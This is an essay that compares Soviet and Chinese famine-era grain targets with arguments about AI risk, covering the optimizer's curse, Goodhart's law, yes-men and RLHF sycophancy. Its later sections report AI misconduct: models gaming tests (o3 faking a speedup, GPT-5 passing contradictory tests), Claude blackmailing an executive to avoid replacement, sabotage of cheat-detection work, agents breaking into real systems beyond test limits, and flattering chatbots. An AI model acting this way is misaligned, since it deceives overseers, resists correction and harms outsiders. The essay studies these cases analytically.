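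A milder target can protect people from a moderate error in the forecast. Suppose a village needs 70 tonnes, and planners forecast a harvest of 100 but the real harvest is 90. If they take everything above 70 from the forecast, the village keeps only 60. If they leave a margin of 20% above its needs, they take 16 tonnes, the village keeps 74, and nobody starves. With a real harvest of 50, however, the same margin leaves only 34 tonnes.

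Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, came close to running the second test on real counties. From 1958 the central government set most counties' grain-yield targets by location, so the target could jump at a boundary while soil and weather stayed much the same. Liu and Zhou compared counties near such boundaries. They estimate that raising the target by one standard deviation led to 18 more deaths per 1,000 people in 1960, more than the entire official death rate of 1957. Higher targets raised deaths by prompting officials to take too much grain. Beliefs in Beijing were the same for both sides of a boundary, so this is good evidence that the target mattered independently of those beliefs.

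### Why searching harder makes errors worse

With close planting, ambition and error compounded each other in a single method. They also compound when a ministry chooses among many methods, even if every trial is run honestly. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this selection effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose a ministry tests ten useless methods once each and adopts the one with the highest result. The trials are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 kilograms per hectare. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's result that the best of ten looks 1.54 standard deviations too good on average. Here that is 77 kilograms per hectare, about the gain Lysenko claimed for vernalization. His evidence had other faults, but a gain of that size could appear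 by luck, without fraud or any real effect.

The expected overestimate is σ × c(n), where σ is the standard deviation of the error and n is the number of methods. The factor c(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

c(n) = ∫ x · n · F(x)^(n−1) · f(x) dx

Here f is the density of that distribution and F(x) is the probability of a draw below x. If the ministry considers only one method, c is zero and even a noisy trial is right on average. If σ is zero, it can search thousands of methods without overestimating any of them. It gets a large overestimate only when the search is wide and the errors are large.

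Repeating the trials reduces σ, so the average of 25 independent trials has a fifth of the error of a single trial. But if staff are afraid to report honestly on a method with a powerful patron, its results will be biased, and repeating the trials won't remove the bias. In the last column of the table, each method has its own fixed bias, typically as large as the error of a single trial.

| Useless methods tested | Overestimate of the best, one honest trial each | 25 honest trials each | 25 trials each, with uncorrected biases |
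|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 2.56 |

The ministry can make the error as small as it likes by running more honest trials. If the trials are biased, doing 25 times as much work leaves it slightly worse off than a single honest trial would, and it mostly chooses the method that people are most afraid to criticize.

A bias that affects every method equally distorts the choice between them less. If every station adds 50 kilograms to every result, the ranking stays the same, though the ministry still expects too much grain. Smith and Winkler make the same point about random errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each is equally likely to look too good or too bad. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If the errors always move together, this falls to 50%, and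 the chosen option is no longer overestimated on average.

Real differences between the methods also reduce the overestimate, since a much better method will usually win, but they reduce it less than the original paper, "The Optimizer's Curse", reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that with three options worth −1, 0 and 1, and a trial error of 1, the average overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time in this case.

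If the trials are unbiased and equally accurate, the method with the best results is still the sensible one to pick, even if its benefit is overestimated. The damage comes from treating the estimate as a fact, by committing seed and labour to the method or raising quotas before the gain is achieved.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was expected beforehand. If the real gains from new seed treatments usually lie within half a unit of zero, and a trial has an error of one unit, the ministry should multiply every measured gain by 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. An apparent gain of 2.5 then becomes 0.5. Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities would come from. A ministry could get rough ones from earlier treatments if it had kept a record of those that failed.

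### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the familiar wording about measures and targets, and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

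David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. In the regressional form, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so the highest score is partly due to luck, as in the optimizer's curse. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the normal range fails outside it. Slightly denser planting may well raise yields, but that is little evidence that planting eight times as densely would. *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayesian correction can deal with the regressional form, while the extremal form is harder to foresee.

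The causal form arises when the measure and the goal are correlated without one causing the other. If chairmen plant chilled seed on their best land, vernalized fields will yield more, but vernalizing the remaining fields will not raise their yields. In the adversarial form, people game the measure. Scott's example is the French tax on windows and doors, whose number was a good guide to the size of a house. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. The Chinese "satellite" fields were a similar response to a prize for high yields.

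The harm this does depends on how large the gap between measure and goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy, meaning how often extreme gaps occur. Real rice yields in 1958 varied within a fairly narrow range, but a report could be off by a factor of a hundred. A report of 450 jin per mu was probably honest, but one of 60,000 had to be false. By celebrating the highest reports, the government was therefore selecting the most exaggerated ones.

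### Reports that match the superior's opinion

The harmful biases in the table are the ones that nobody corrects, and fear of prison is only one reason people don't correct them. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that ordinary pay can have a similar effect. When a firm wants an employee to work at finding something out but cannot check the answer directly, the supervisor compares the report with his own opinion. An employee who can guess that opinion earns more by moving the report toward it, even if he has no other reason to mislead anyone.

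Suppose an agronomist measures a gain of 4 kilograms per hectare from chilled seed, while his superior expects 80. If he gives both figures equal weight, he reports 42. A superior who knows this can double the report and subtract 80 to recover the 4. But if one agronomist gives the superior's opinion a weight of one tenth and another gives it nine tenths, the superior cannot tell which correction to apply. In Prendergast's model, the superior corrects for conformity accurately on average, so his decisions are less informed but not biased. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao departed from this model because wishful thinking probably kept him from discounting the inflated harvest figures enough.

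Mao eventually looked for information outside the hierarchy. After the disaster in Xinyang came to light in late 1960, he asked his bodyguards, whose promotions did not depend on their villages' yields, to visit home and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi learned the scale of the famine by spending about two months in his home area in Hunan in early 1961.

Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, and accept less effort, so that employees stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both full effort and true reports, so pressure for results need not lead to dishonesty. But this works only if people trust the contract. An official who had watched Peng Dehuai lose his post over a private letter would have had little reason to believe a promise that the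 Party rewarded bad news.

Even an adviser who wants nearly what his superior wants may distort his advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the decision maker except that he ignores the value to her of rejecting every project. He recommends a project that looks good to her over one he knows to be better, because she might turn the better one down. Soviet geneticists may have promised new varieties in four to five years for a similar reason, since an honest estimate of ten years might have got them no breeding programme at all.

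Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that the problem is really one of government, since a firm full of yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt. This is partly right, but bankruptcy can come late. Fan and colleagues mention Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive fired two dissenting chief risk managers shortly before the bank collapsed in 2008.

### How little a ministry can see

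Conformity distorts what subordinates know, while Scott's argument is about knowledge that never enters the reports. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he writes that states simplify land and people until officials who have never been there can count and tax them, which he calls making them legible.

His main example is forestry in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials thought of a forest as a yearly income from timber and firewood. Foresters measured sample plots, sorted the trees into five sizes and calculated how much they could cut. Then they replanted with spruce or pine of a single age in straight rows, so that the forest matched their tables. The new forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century. But clearing away the undergrowth and dead wood had removed what replenished the soil, and once the old soil was exhausted, growth fell sharply.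 Storms and pests also did more damage where all the trees were alike.

The foresters made both kinds of mistake. They set a target that left out the fodder, thatch and medicines villagers took from the forest, and they didn't include the soil in their model. The second mistake lasted so long partly because trees grow slowly, so the evidence against it appeared generations after planting.

Scott's account fits close planting well. The right density varies from one paddy to the next, and the older farmers whom Mao later mentioned knew more about it than the officials who set the figure. It fits Lysenko's campaigns less well, because the central government already had the knowledge it needed and rejected it. Vavilov's 115 test sites were a state project that measured how local conditions affected crops, and Konstantinov's figures came from official variety trials. Leaving decisions to people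 on the spot would have helped in both countries, but in the Soviet Union, listening to the ministry's own statisticians would have helped too.

DeLong complains that Scott gives too little credit to Friedrich Hayek, who had argued decades earlier that no central board could gather what producers know about their own circumstances. In Hayek's account, market prices convey some of this knowledge. China had closed its private grain markets by the time of the famine, so, as Fan and colleagues point out, Beijing could not learn of the shortage from a jump in grain prices. DeLong also replied to Scott in 2010 that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. The relief sent to Hebei in 1956 supports him, because officials had to know which province had lost its crop before they could send it.

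### Whether a harsh target always produces false reports

Someone could object that harsh targets and false beliefs are not separate causes in practice. If officials punish every shortfall, people will lie to them, so the harsh target produces the false beliefs.

Harsh pressure to meet a target is neither sufficient nor necessary for false beliefs. Pressure and honest information occurred together in the Soviet atomic project, where the physicists had every reason to fear Stalin but nobody could have hidden a failed test. Khrushchev, by contrast, kept his false beliefs about Lysenko's cows and fertilizer in the 1950s, when the critics he denounced no longer faced execution.

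A harsh target can lead people to lie in either direction. Soviet farm chairmen understated their harvests in the hope of a lower quota, while Chinese officials overstated theirs because their superiors judged them on yields.

China's own record is a closer test, because compulsory procurement began in 1953. Procurement still normally fell when a province's output did, except in 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues found that the relationship was slightly reversed in 1959, so provinces with larger losses tended to face higher procurement, though this could be chance. Quotas alone evidently did not stop news of poor harvests from getting through. Early in 1958, however, Mao had attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun for their caution until both openly confessed to mistakes, and he promoted enthusiasts such as Ke Qingshi. This suggests that punishing doubters caused much of the damage. But yield targets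 also jumped at about that time, so the timing is not enough to fully separate the effect of the targets from that of the punishment.

The comparison of counties supports the objection better. Kung and Chen found that excessive procurement was more closely linked to officials' career prospects than to their ideology. An ambitious official with a higher target also had more reason to exaggerate, so some of the extra deaths that Liu and Zhou attribute to higher targets probably resulted from false reports.

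This makes the second test harder to apply, because a lower target might also have changed the beliefs. If officials had kept exaggerating just as much, a lower target would have worked only as a safety margin, like the extra 20% left to the village. It would have saved more people if it had also made officials more honest. Liu and Zhou's estimate includes both effects.

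## Whether state catastrophes show incompetence or the power of optimization

Soviet and Chinese leaders set harsh grain targets and held false beliefs about farming, so people can use the resulting famines to support opposite conclusions about artificial intelligence. Someone who fears a powerful AI system built around a single goal can point to governments that put grain ahead of nearly everything else while millions starved. A sceptic can answer that these governments wanted more grain and got less, so the famines show how much harm incompetent rulers can do but are poor evidence about a system that is good at achieving its goal.

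### Who argues what

The best-known recent warning about AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both also worked on *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which argues that an AI system far more capable than people would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. The argument depends on the AI's competence, and one of its examples is Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

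Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, challenges this kind of argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. One of her objections is that it would also imply that corporations are an existential risk, since they pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and don't aim at human welfare as such. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to wipe out humanity. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers her objections or that a slight change to the argument avoids them.

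Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, without becoming a separate power that people must contain. They doubt that anyone would entrust something important to a system that followed instructions with disastrous literalness, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes invention from the products built on it and from the gradual adoption of those products, and stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product.

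Slow adoption protects people from a bad technology only if they are allowed to refuse it. Soviet farms were not allowed to refuse when the government ordered them to vernalize their seed.

Grace's comparison can be extended to states. They are a harder test than corporations, since a state can outlaw its competitors and jail its critics. The sceptic's argument would then run as follows:

1. The warning is that a powerful agent does enormous harm when it pursues one goal and ignores everything else, as the Soviet and Chinese governments supposedly did.
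2. Those governments failed at their own goal, because harvests fell.
3. They failed because they had false beliefs about plants, farms and the size of the harvest.
4. A skilled optimizer has mostly true beliefs about whatever affects its goal, so it would not fail in this way.
5. The famines are therefore evidence about incompetence and do not show that skilled optimization is dangerous.

Even if every step of this argument were right, it would show only that the famines don't support the warning about optimization. Skilled optimization could still be dangerous for other reasons.

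### Growing grain and collecting it

The governments only partly failed at their own goal, because they were quite good at taking grain even though they were bad at growing it.

According to official figures, China harvested 661 million tonnes of grain from 1958 to 1961, 15% less than the 780 million that four harvests like 1957's would have produced. Over the same four years the state collected 200 million tonnes, 9% more than four times what it collected in 1957. Even in Guangshan county, officials had collected 83% of their extreme levy before they began searching for hidden grain.

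The state collected grain successfully for only a short time. It sold some of the grain back to villages, and by 1961 it was collecting less than in 1957 and importing food. A ruler who cared only about supplying the cities would have done better to leave farmers strong enough to work. But collection remained successful through 1959 and 1960, when most of the victims died. A planner can therefore do great harm by being competent at one task for a few years, even while failing at others.

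Collecting grain was probably easier because officials could weigh a delivery the day it arrived, while the effect of planting density took months to appear.

AI systems are also most capable where checking is easy. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks. A programmer can test such a copy within minutes, whereas the effects of an economic policy may take years to appear. An AI system might therefore become very good at acquiring money or access to computers while still being wrong about what its plans would do to a country. Such a system would resemble the Chinese state, which was skilled at collection but failed at farming. The sceptic's argument leaves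 out this possibility because it treats competence as a single quantity.

### What truer beliefs would change

The strongest reply to the sceptic is that false beliefs did ruin the harvests, and a more capable system would have more accurate beliefs, so it would not plant wheat at eight times the right density. But whether people would be better off would depend on what the system was trying to do.

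Suppose a village needs 70 tonnes of grain and harvests 90. One ministry intends to leave it 70 tonnes, and a harsher one intends to leave it 50. Each takes whatever it thinks the village harvested above that amount.

| Harvest the ministry believes in (tonnes) | Village keeps, if the ministry means to leave 70 | Village keeps, if the ministry means to leave 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 (the truth) | 70 | 50 |
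| 75 | 85 | 65 |

When the ministry knows the true harvest, the village gets exactly what the ministry intends it to have. If the ministry had believed an inflated report, the village keeps 10 more tonnes once the ministry learns the truth, even under the harsher policy. This was roughly China's situation in 1959. But if the farm chairman had hidden 15 tonnes, as Soviet chairmen tried to do by understating their harvests, the village loses those 15 tonnes, and under the harsher ministry it goes hungrier because officials are better informed.

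False beliefs also eventually undermine the people who act on them, as they did in China once output collapsed. A harsh ministry that understood farming could have avoided the collapse and kept taking nearly everything farmers grew above bare subsistence for decades.

One weakness of this reply is that some predictions may not get much better however capable the system is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting political events, because chance limits what anyone can predict. If they are right, an advanced system could still make the kind of mistake that Chinese planners made, at least in politics and economics. It would be less likely to be wrong about how wheat plants compete, which a cheap experiment can settle.

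The reply also assumes a bad target. Better prediction makes a system with a good target safer, as in the middle column, so much of the disagreement is about which targets AI systems will have. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned, meaning that they behave much as their developers intend. He is still very worried about future models. A sceptic could agree with him about current models without sharing that worry, and current models' behaviour would not settle whether he or the sceptic is right.

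### Passing the test without doing the task

In one well-studied kind of failure, an AI model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is measured. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 did this repeatedly. One task was to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time.

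Later that year, ImpossibleBench provided a cleaner measurement. It changed the automatic tests for ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so passing them meant that it had cheated or at least ignored the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

These models had accurate information about what the tests checked, so the sceptic can't attribute the failures to ignorance. They resemble the village officials behind the "satellite" fields of 1958, who knew what visitors wanted to see. In both cases, the inflated results mislead the people who receive them. Developers who trusted such scores would greatly overestimate how well their model can program.

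The comparison is limited because Chinese officials who refused to exaggerate harvests risked their jobs or worse, while a model learns to cheat because its training rewarded answers that passed the tests. The developer may be able to fix the tests and retrain the model, which is far easier than reforming a frightened bureaucracy. But the developer has to find the flaw first, which is harder when the model cheats well.

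### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A model can cheat on a test without affecting anything outside it. Researchers have also studied whether models will harm people to achieve goals their developers didn't want.

In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic let 16 models from several companies manage email at fictional firms. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs. This took some planning, since the model had to connect facts from separate emails and write a credible threat.

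The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rate can't be used to predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models misbehaved mainly because they thought nobody would be hurt.

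A second experiment, which Anthropic published in November 2025, linked cheating to worse behaviour. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. When later asked to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. If the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

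The blackmail and the sabotage resemble the Chinese state's skill at collecting grain more than its failure to grow it. The model mostly interpreted its situation correctly and acted effectively, and it did harm because of the goal it was pursuing. But these were short tasks in artificial settings, and no model had to sustain its plan for months against people trying to stop it.

The real incidents of 2026 are harder to classify as incompetence or the power of optimization. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases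 as severe.

If Claude believed what it was told, these break-ins resemble the farm director's mistake with his "toughened" wheat. Anthropic took roughly this view in a letter to Congress. According to a list of criticisms reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the letter attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and the company later walked the statement back. One could test this by rerunning the same tasks while telling Claude the truth about its connection. If it stopped, the false belief was necessary for the harm. It would also matter whether Claude had seen signs that the systems were real and carried on anyway.

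Staff at the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The staff had given it internet access deliberately, so a configuration mistake cannot explain this. The task counted getting the data as success, and leaving outsiders alone was only a limit on how the model was supposed to do it. That looks more like a badly chosen target pursued with some skill than incompetence. But the incident was an accident during a test of something else, so there was no comparison group to show which change would have prevented it.

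### Failing in a different way each time

A model can also fail without consistently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right seed rate for a field is 120 kilograms per hectare. One official orders 160 every year, and another alternates between 80 and 160. Both are wrong by 40 every year, so both have an average squared error of 1,600. The first official's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance because his orders average 120.

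Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They measured it on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. Variance accounted for a larger share of errors when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were less consistent, though about as accurate.

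Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which means the models improved more quickly at learning the right goal than at pursuing it consistently.

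The researchers conclude that future AI failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are the best experimental support for the sceptic, since an agent that keeps changing course will have trouble carrying out a long harmful plan.

However, a model can become better at pursuing a goal even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If total error falls from 100 to 10 while the share due to variance rises from 40% to 60%, bias falls from 60 to 4 and variance from 40 to 6. The models in the study were also much less capable than those of late 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinating in summer 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. It is a work of advocacy, but agents that coordinate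 like this are clearly coherent enough to do some damage.

The tasks in the study also had correct answers, so they could not show what happens when the people who train a model reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. As models improve, their variance should shrink and they should learn their training goal better, but a mistake in the goal itself would remain and could come to account for most of the error. For example, a model could learn perfectly to pass faulty tests.

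Lysenkoism shows another difficulty in interpreting these results. If a ministry sincerely wants more grain but orders every farm to plant at four times the right density, it makes the same error everywhere. By this measure, its error is nearly all bias, even though nothing is wrong with its goal. A false belief can cause consistent failure as easily as a bad goal can, so distinguishing systematic errors from scattered ones doesn't settle which of the two explanations of the famine is correct.

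Incoherent failures vary from case to case, as when damp seed goes mouldy in one barn but not in the next. The campaigns did so much harm partly because they made the same mistakes everywhere. If each village had chosen its own bad planting density, some would have done better than others and neighbours could have copied them. Hägele and colleagues found something similar when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers: variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. They note that an agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again. A farm that has sown all its seed has the same problem.

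### METR's review of October 2026

The sceptic's argument already has a practical use in judging whether current AI models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The first of its eight main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed.

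METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

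This resembles a village that keeps some grain because inspectors cannot find it. The village is safer, but only until the inspectors get better at searching, and its safety doesn't show that they mean well. Anthropic lists much the same worry among the limitations of its own report, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

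Skorburg (2026) makes a similar argument about reliability in *Will AI Harm Us?* He thinks current AI agents are too unreliable to take over, but that this protection will not last. His example is Waymo, which first ran its self-driving taxis with safety drivers in a few sunny suburbs of Phoenix and used what it learned there to improve them. By June 2026 the taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo's early service worked rather like a trial plot. An AI system's unreliability protects people much less if they give it access to everything at once.

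One of the limits already seemed to be moving in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research, which would help produce more capable models.

METR had to rely on Anthropic more in October than in November. The October review used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it kept all its conclusions. In November METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and it had extensive access to other unpublished data. That access matters because the October reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there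 were one.

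## AI advisors trained to win approval

Developers train most chatbots partly on what people like, and people tend to like agreement. Chatbots can therefore learn sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, much as the employees in Prendergast's model of yes-men shift their reports toward the boss's opinion. The newest measurements suggest that much of this sycophancy develops before the approval training.

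### How approval training works

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. Approval training usually comes next. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by scoring answers. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before.

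Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to a small bias. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for approval training.) In the standard reward model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects it 55% of the time. The scores then differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes for a high score. The odds of agreeing therefore grow by a factor of (55/45)^β.

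| β | Agrees 50% of the time before training | Agrees 10% before | Agrees 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

With β at 10, an initially undecided model ends up agreeing with the mistake 88% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly split. A model that was already confident of the right answer changes much less.

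If raters instead prefer the correction 55% of the time, then by the same arithmetic, training at β = 10 cuts agreement from 50% to 12%. Strong preferences also count for more than mild ones. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth is so blatant that 95% of raters reject it, the average score gap is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11. The reward model therefore scores correction slightly higher on average. Whether approval training makes a chatbot more sycophantic thus depends on what the raters reward.

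### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), the best-known early study, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the mistake, even though they named the right poet when asked.

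To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared. It labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and the researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, roughly the size of the bias in the example above, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the two preferences conflicted whenever the user was wrong.

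On 266 common misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. An honest advisor seems to win much more approval by giving reasons, though this helps less where the user most needs the correction.

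Shapira and colleagues repeated this kind of test with several public reward models. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of questions, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user rose on questions where the reward model scored endorsements higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

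Because some agreement is deserved, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used a grader that considered whether the user was right, and applied it to three collections of human choices. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to flatter seems concentrated in certain kinds of questions.

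### Sycophancy before approval training

Most researchers had tested only finished models, which can't show when sycophancy appeared. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

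Approval training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before approval training. On the personal-advice test, for example, the model Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after learning to predict text, 74.5% after imitating example answers and 73.7% after approval training. The imitation stage used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as approval training, depending on the model.

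This is good evidence that raters aren't the only cause, but they may still contribute. Larger models that had themselves been through approval training wrote many of the example answers. A small model could pick up the habit by copying those answers, much as Soviet students learned Lysenko's biology from textbooks without anyone threatening them. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the larger models' developers keep their training methods secret. The three models are also tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

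### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case where user approval probably made a major chatbot worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

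The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings might be especially risky because users are rating answers to their own questions, while a hired rater who reads a stranger's mistaken question may not share the mistake. OpenAI's account doesn't test this, because so many things changed at once.

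Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Nobody had silenced the testers, but their managers gave more weight to a measure of how much people liked the model, and that measure was what had gone wrong.

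OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had agreed that the poster did. The models said the poster had not behaved badly in 51% of cases. Because the community had faulted every poster, a model that guessed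 would also have looked lenient, so the comparison with human advisers is more informative.

Researchers then measured the effect in two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about an invented conflict, along with either a flattering or a more critical answer from an AI. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not.

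| Change with flattering advice (on a 7-point scale) | Invented conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
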